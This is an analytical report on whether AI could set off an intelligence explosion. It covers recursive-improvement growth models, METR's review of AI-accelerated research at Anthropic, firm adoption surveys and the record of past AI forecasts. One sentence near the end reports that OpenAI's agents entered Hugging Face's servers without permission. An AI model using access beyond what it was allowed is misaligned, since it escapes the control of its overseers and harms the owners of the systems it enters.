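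Thorstad also argues that the burden of proof is on proponents. In Bostrom's model of an explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Rapid growth usually slows, so Thorstad wants unusually strong evidence that this growth would continue through several tenfold increases. Proponents can reply that long periods of accelerating growth have happened before. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that growth in both population and the economy had sped up greatly over the past million years. But population growth eventually slowed, and Thorstad uses it as one of his own examples.

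Thorstad's other reasons, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, include bottlenecks, physical and financial constraints, and evidence that exponential improvements in hardware bring only linear gains in what computers achieve. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware that doubled every two years, AI would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad reasonably asks what that could mean.

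### A model of the loop

In a simple model, the quality of AI software, S, is proportional to Eʳ, where E is all the research effort so far and *r* is the returns to research effort that Chan and colleagues estimated. Doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if *r* is 0.5.

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good can do the work of twice as many researchers on the same computers. Doubling S requires multiplying the total effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. The workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few take the times shown below.

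| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 10.7 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 8.5 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 7.6 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| Total for five | 34 months | 48 months | 60 months | 31 years |
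| Total for infinitely many | 41 months | 110 months | No limit | No limit |

With *r* at 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and all later progress happens within about 41 months. With *r* at 1, the software improves at a steady exponential rate. With *r* at 0.5, it never stops improving, but the fifth doubling alone takes sixteen years.

If *r* is only slightly above 1, growth is much less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. With *r* at 1.2, there would be nearly seven doublings in the first five years, compared with five at a steady pace. Growth would run away only towards the end of nine years, leaving plenty of time for factors outside the model to slow or stop it.

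In this model, Thorstad's example of Moore's law gives *r* a value of about 5, far above the threshold for runaway growth, even though research productivity fell steeply. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while chipmakers increased their research effort about eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Growth didn't run away because transistors don't design chips by themselves, so doubling their number didn't double the number of engineers. This doesn't show that *r* is above 1 for AI, but it does mean that falling research productivity isn't enough to rule out runaway growth.

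### What is the value of *r*?

Chan and colleagues' central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. In the model above, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the process would end after about nine years at 1.2 and about three and a half years at 1.9. But their uncertainty ranges also allow for a slowdown.

Other estimates are no more conclusive. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a middle value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, and progress soon stalls. At 3.6, each takes about 0.6 times as long. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier found a value slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and higher values for some other kinds of software.

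The number *r* is hard to estimate because companies hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time. If the extra computers produced some of the progress that an economist credits to the extra researchers, the estimate will be too high. Ord's version of the model also includes a "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which twice as many researchers working at once get less than twice as much done because they duplicate some of each other's work. The effect might be severe at a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers.

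Ord points out that the model might instead be too cautious. It treats better software as a way to run more researchers on the same computers, without making any of them more intelligent, so it describes an explosion of labour. If AI could also make its successors cleverer, progress might be faster.

His paper uses *r* for the exponent in the growth equation, which equals 2 − 1/*r* in this report's notation. The threshold is 1 in both notations, but other values differ, so his 1.5 corresponds to 2 here.

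### What the model leaves out

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI would become infinitely capable. Physics limits how much computation any machine can do, and even perfect software needs some computation. Walsh adds that improvement in intelligence might run into limits that nobody has discovered. Chalmers doubts that people are near those limits, because it would be surprising if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum. Yudkowsky compares the appeal to limits to saying that a supernova is harmless because it isn't infinitely hot. Limits rule out infinite capability, but the practical question is how many times software could double in quality before reaching them. Five doublings would make it 32 times as good, and ten about a thousand times as good.

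Some problems are also so hard that faster computers barely help. If a puzzle takes twice as long with every piece you add, a computer a thousand times faster can solve one with only ten more pieces in the same time. Walsh concludes that even a superhuman intelligence couldn't solve some problems well. He is right, but people can't solve those problems well either, so a machine could fail at all of them and still be far better than we are at research.

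The model also assumes that AI does all the work. If people still had to do 10% of it and everything else had to wait for them, infinitely fast AI would speed up research only tenfold. At 1%, the limit would be a hundredfold. Yudkowsky accepts some loss of this kind, and guesses that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fifty-fold, as would happen if about 2% of the work didn't get any faster.

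Training a new model takes time too. With *r* at 2, the tenth doubling would take about 16 days. But if every doubling required a three-month training run, doublings would stop getting faster at the fifth. Such a delay would rule out the vertical asymptote that Ord considers hard to reach, though growth could still be faster than exponential if each cycle brought a larger proportional gain than the last. Some improvements, such as a way to run an existing model with less computing power, don't require a new training run.

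### Would scarce computing power stop it?

Researchers argue most about the omission of computing power for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, each would get a thousandth as much computing power, and many might have too little to test their ideas.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. One common formula for the pace of research is (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p), where L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power for experiments, and both start at 1. When p is negative, a shortage of either limits progress, and even a fairly small disagreement about p changes that limit greatly. If p is −0.4, infinite labour speeds up research only 5.7 times while C stays at 1. If p is −0.2, the limit is 32 times, and as p approaches zero the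 limit disappears.

In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that experiments would be a serious bottleneck, because promising ideas often fail and people find the good ones by trying them. Davidson replied that very capable AI researchers would waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. He doubted that estimates of p from other industries apply to AI research, particularly when extended to a workforce thousands of times larger.

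Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter in the same year with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their first analysis, they found that labour could easily replace computing power. In their second, they accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as the best models grow, and found that research needs both. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. If they do, a company can test thousands of ideas using little computing power for each; otherwise, it has to wait for time on its largest computers.

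The debate remained open in 2026. Ord and Davidson both treat computing power as roughly fixed during an explosion. This simplifies the mathematics but doesn't show that research would continue at full speed. METR did not find a significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company was adding computing power quickly, and the worry is that AI labour would grow a thousandfold while the supply of chips didn't. A company could get better evidence by giving some of its research teams a tenth of their usual computing power and measuring how much they slowed down.

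Even with a fairly tight bottleneck, progress might still seem fast to outsiders. If p were −0.4, research could still go more than five times as fast, and ten years of progress would take about 21 months.

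## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research at the leading companies, though probably by much less than the companies' most striking figures suggest. The best outside estimate comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to and guessed that AI accounts for most of the increase. People still choose what to work on, and the companies hold most of the evidence about how much AI is helping.

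### Who writes the code?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts the lines its records attribute to Claude, and considers this a cautious measure because the records have gaps and ordinary software, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. Google reports a similar rise, according to TechSpot, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% more recently, though Google may count differently.

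These percentages don't measure research speed. A researcher who used to spend a fifth of the week writing code and now leaves all of it to Claude saves at most one day in five.

Output per person is more informative. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company admits that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores quality. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that engineers' other work limits how much faster coding can raise their output. If that work used to take half their time, and each line of code still requires as much of it, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has also reduced the other work, or that engineers now produce a lot of code nobody would have bothered to write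 by hand.

AI certainly does some work that people would not otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work if it would never have assigned anyone to make them.

### What counts as leading?

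Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes level 4 as AI being able to do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

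Claude can "lead" a task at level 4 without deciding what Anthropic investigates. For example, a person may choose the problem by telling Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all to level 4.

Anthropic based the ratings on internal documents such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and its own models did the rating. The ratings may be fair, but outsiders can't repeat the exercise without the documents.

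OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

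OpenAI also calculated that its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. It counts eight hours of running time as an agent workday, so one agent running for 24 hours would count as three workdays even if it achieved nothing. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that it also had much more computing power than in 2025. High-level planning still accounted for a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

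### Better at running experiments than choosing them

Claude already does some well-defined research tasks better than people. Anthropic gives each new model the same test of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't become 52 times faster.

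In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using roughly $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

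To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers hypothetically went wrong at one moment in ten, it would prefer the suggestions of a model that scored 64% on the first set and 20% on the second only about 24% of the time overall.

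Outside researchers have found a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred their own approaches, though they also know the problems best.

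In November, Epoch AI tried six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

How much this matters depends on where progress in AI comes from. Anthropic argues that great ideas are rare and that most progress is incremental, as researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, similarly argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels, because persistence can uncover many easy gains. This is plausible for improvements that a quick test can confirm, but less so for deciding whether to use months of computing power on a new kind of model, because a company can make only a few such attempts.

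### Why automating 80% of the steps may not make research five times faster

Suppose a research project has ten steps, and each takes a person one day. AI then takes over eight of them.

| Situation | AI's eight steps | People's two steps | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 days (people do them) | 2 days | 10 days | None |
| AI works instantly | 0 days | 2 days | 2 days | 5-fold |
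| People also have to check AI's work | 0 days | 4 days | 4 days | 2.5-fold |
| Same, but AI needs a day | 1 day | 4 days | 5 days | 2-fold |
| AI produces far more results to check | 1 day | 9 days | 10 days | None |

The speed-up is fivefold only if the remaining two steps take no longer than before. If they take longer because people have to read, check and choose between everything AI produces, the gain shrinks and may disappear. The team in the last row might still learn more from its ten days than it used to, since AI ran more experiments, but it wouldn't finish any sooner.

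Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Claude now also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

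### What METR found at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and wording. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

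Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of research speed. Zvi puts the card's estimate of the speedup at 1.5-fold or more. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7-fold, and METR's estimate of 1.9-fold is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

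METR's 1.9-fold figure is closer to Anthropic's August statement than it looks, because it includes acceleration from all causes, not only AI. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one. AI would then have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is less than double. METR's broader range for the total acceleration is 1.3 to 3. If the 80% share held across that range, AI's contribution would be between 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold, but METR considers that share very uncertain too.

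According to Infobae, METR gave two reasons its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI improves fastest, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. By October, staff who used the best internal model were estimating their gain at about twelvefold in informal Slack polls.

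METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a trial in early 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced programmers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at judging how much time the tools save.

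Even if individual productivity really did rise twelvefold, the whole company might speed up only 1.6-fold. That would happen if the gain applied to about 40% of the work and waiting that determine the pace of progress, and the rest took as long as before.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's redactions are a larger worry because they leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

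### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without setting off runaway growth. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published the same month by Cunningham and colleagues, similarly found the feedback "not currently strong enough", though strengthening.

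Any calculation of this kind has to assume how much an improvement in AI adds to research effort, and how much that added effort then improves AI. The second quantity is *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose that making AI 10% better adds only 3% to research effort, because people and computers still supply most of it. If *r* is 1.5, the extra effort makes AI about 4.5% better, which leads to a further gain of about 2%, and the gains keep shrinking. Naam's estimate is lower still, at a further gain of only 1–2% for every 10% improvement in AI.

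For the feedback to sustain itself, a 10% improvement in AI has to lead to another 10% improvement. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, the first improvement would have to add between about 5% and 8% to research effort. The amount it actually adds should rise as AI takes over more of the work. If AI did all the research and computing power were no constraint, it would add 10%, which is more than enough. So the feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough later, without any change in how hard new ideas are to find.

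In September, Naam argued in part that nobody could yet see progress accelerating. METR's report weakened that point in Anthropic's case, but it didn't answer his argument about diminishing returns. Garicano and Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each further step requires more research spending. According to Noahpinion, their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

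METR's findings are hard to weigh against Naam's because they cover different companies. METR studied Anthropic, while Naam's later analysis uses task data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed. OpenAI's agents might fail at many ordinary tasks while Anthropic's agents speed up its research considerably.

### The missing experiment

Outside access to the companies should improve. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to its employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But Anthropic's control over METR's work went beyond redactions. According to Globaia, METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check before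 METR reached any conclusions.

According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its models' perplexity has improved during pretraining, the stage at which they learn to predict text, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If every company published it for the same text, outsiders could compare their progress but still wouldn't know how much of it AI had caused.

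Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research requires a randomised trial inside an AI company, run by outsiders, and no company has published one. METR's 2025 trial could serve as a template. The evaluators would randomly assign some research projects to use the newest AI and others to use last year's, with equal staff and computing power. Judges who didn't know which AI each project had used would then score the results. Using last year's AI would measure only the gain since then, but it would disrupt the company less than banning AI. The trial would still slow some projects, but a company that is calling for slower progress has less reason than most to object to that.

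## Why has the economy changed less than the test scores?

A test measures what an AI model can do, but the economy changes only when companies turn that ability into products and people reorganise their work around them. By late 2026 about a quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, and most firms in other surveys reported little or no effect on their profits or productivity. This is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will soon automate AI research, because a few laboratories could automate their research before most other firms had changed anything.

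### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known alternative to calling the singularity either imminent or a hoax. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool and not a new species, though still important, and they dismiss superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

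They separate invention, application and adoption. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as an application, and individuals using the editor to make simple apps as early adoption. Benchmarks test the invention, so they don't show whether the application is useful.

The speed of each stage is limited by something different. Invention is limited by how fast researchers can find ideas and run experiments. Application depends on making a product reliable, which often means releasing it to a few users, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. An assistant that books the right flight nine times in ten would do well on a test, but few people would trust it to book their holidays. Adoption depends on how quickly organisations can change. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to train its staff, satisfy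 its regulator and decide who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. In work like this, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do.

Electricity is the standard precedent. According to the economist Paul David, as summarised in 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), electrification raised productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about forty years after electricity became available. Owners had first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the same factory layout, and the gains came when they redesigned the building.

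The comparison is imperfect because a motor could not redesign the factory, while a sufficiently capable AI might plan the reorganisation and do some of the new jobs itself. That would shorten delays caused by a lack of skill, but have much less effect on delays people impose on purpose, such as drug trials and safety inspections.

### Revisions and replies

In September 2025 the two researchers published a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their thesis had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, and they told these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. One model, whether weak or strong, is little evidence for or against a theory about decades of adoption. The researchers are consistent on this point, but it makes their theory slow to test. They acknowledge that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people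 who hold them.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that adoption was already faster than the thesis implied, because professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. Survey data partly support him. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in late 2025, while only about 18% of firms reported using AI.

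In November 2025, several of the *AI 2027* authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a much stronger AGI, which would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagree about how likely these developments are in the next few years.

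Later critics have been less conciliatory. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is the motive argument applied to the other side, and it settles just as little. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a better objection. Its author understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades towards something very like AGI that could replace people in much of what they do. If that is his view, "normal" is the wrong word for it, and he disagrees with many proponents mostly about speed.

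### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a survey of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels that each answer every twelve weeks. Since November 2025, the survey has asked whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of employers said yes. The share was about 22% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share kept rising at the same rate, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029.

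The U.S. Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use in November 2025, which makes longer comparisons unreliable. Before then, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes. By February 2026, about 30% of them said yes to the broader question, as the programmer Simon Willison shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Much of that increase must come from the change in wording.

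The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering yes hardly moved from about a quarter, but "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

Counting firms understates how much of the economy uses AI, because most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. But these figures also overstate how heavily firms use AI, because a firm counts as a user even if it used AI only once in two weeks.

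Other surveys produce much higher numbers because they ask different people. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of small-business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these owners, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully built it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for such a programme are probably keener on AI than most.

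### Little effect on profits so far

For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June on behalf of the consultancy McKinsey. Only 37% credited AI with any positive effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. They call this essentially unchanged from the year before, when Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported 39%. Yet the share of respondents at large organisations who said they were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

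The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its impact significant also stayed at about 6%, which suggests that benefits weren't growing much at the firms that already had some.

In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. They may be overestimating the gains, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. The gains could also be real without raising earnings. An accountant who finishes a report by lunchtime and spends the afternoon tidying her inbox has become more productive without earning her employer more money. When every firm in an industry saves money, competition may also lead them to lower their prices, so earnings can stay flat while customers are better off.

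Executives see little productivity growth either. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which would be useful but far less than a singularity implies.

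### Much more code, slightly more software

AI should have changed output most in software, and two studies have tracked what happened to the extra code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. The company paid for AI tools and didn't limit their use, so conditions were unusually favourable for raising output.

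In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so the researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate the general trend. Their main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

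Reviewing became the bottleneck. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, which is reassuring, but the reversal rate would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. The study also can't show how much the extra code was worth.

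*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at stages closer to the customer. It matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub. With autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent in the study, output changed as follows.

| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
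|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits led to only 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps. The data don't show which, and they leave out software that companies write for their own use.

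Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human effort. They estimate that the two are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This corresponds to a p of −3 in the earlier formula for research output, (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p). If L is AI-written code and C is human effort, unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26% while human effort stayed fixed. The equal weights are only an illustration.

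### What the paying customers show

Consumers adopted AI much faster than firms did. Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its launch. This is OpenAI's own count, and it includes people who ask only one question a week.

Revenue has grown quickly too, but most of the figures are annualised, usually by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, and those that follow are unaudited. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion at the end of September. A 75% rise in about seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may have counted different things. For Anthropic, Reuters cited a single source for more than $65 billion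 by the end of July. Taken at face value, the latest figures for the two companies add up to about 0.4% of US GDP, even if all the revenue came from American customers.

In the best available data, a small group of customers provides most of AI companies' business revenue. The payments company Ramp tracks more than 85,000 American firms, and 56.8% of them paid for AI in October 2026 (Inc. Russia, 2026). The median firm spent $16.32 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the firms supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could classify. Ramp's customers are more digital than most firms, so the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) probably overstates adoption by saying that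 more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, a figure that appears to come from Ramp.

Firms that spend $10,200 a month per employee on AI, and increase their spending, presumably find it useful, though some are start-ups spending their investors' money. Their spending is good evidence that AI isn't all hype, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is close. Businesses also pay for useful software that is far from superintelligent, such as spreadsheets, and a company's revenue can grow tenfold if ten times as many people buy the same product. Revenue can also understate growth in use when prices fall. The average price Ramp's customers paid to process a given amount of text fell by 21% in a month, so they could process about 27% more text for the same money.

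### Could an explosion start in a few laboratories?

Slow adoption barely counts against the forecasts for 2027 and 2028. Lifland and colleagues predict that AI will outperform human researchers at an AI company, which could happen even if no hospital or bank used it. About a quarter of American firms would probably be using AI now whether or not that was about to happen, so the survey doesn't help us judge their forecast. It is much better evidence against the claim that the singularity is already here, if that means a visible upheaval in ordinary life.

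The studies of software output are more relevant because AI laboratories also write software and struggle to review it. If people remain as hard to replace in AI research as Demirer and colleagues found in software, even unlimited AI-written code would speed up research only modestly. But laboratories can try to automate reviewing too, and if AI's judgement becomes good enough, the need for human review would no longer hold research back.

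Adoption also helps pay for AI companies' chips. If demand doesn't spread far beyond programmers, these companies will find it harder to keep increasing their computing power, and research could slow. This is a real risk because spending is concentrated among 1% of Ramp's customers, which is only about 850 firms.

Even after an intelligence explosion, many of the limits on adoption would remain. A superhuman researcher might design a drug in an afternoon, but patients in a trial would take just as long to respond. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about research in 2027 while Narayanan and Kapoor are right that hospitals change slowly. However, these limits apply to AI that people choose to use, and OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without its permission.

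## How well have past forecasts done, on both sides?

Every well-known forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed set that date too early. Forecasts of AI test scores a year ahead have been much more accurate, and recent ones have more often been too low than too high. Sceptics have a good record on robots and self-driving cars, but a poor one on language and mathematics. Many people on both sides never gave a date, so nobody can check their predictions.

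### Dates that have come and gone

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. They couldn't in 1985, and they still can't. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had made narrower predictions, including that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. They were right that computers would do both, but wrong by decades about when. Chess took 39 years. The theorem took 38 if you count the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem a program solved in 1996, and longer if you think that wasn't important enough.

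Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built by then. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 still has four years left. He also said that hardware levelling off in the early 2000s would be a sign that he was wrong, and this partly happened. Processors' clock speeds stopped rising around 2005, but chipmakers put several processors on each chip and computing kept getting cheaper.

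Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a prediction that had failed. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after that date. His two main dates, 2029 and 2045, are still to come.

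These famous failures are not a fair sample of what researchers believed. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most apparently thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. People who expect a long wait have less reason to publish a date, and journalists have less reason to report it.

### How 86% becomes 42%

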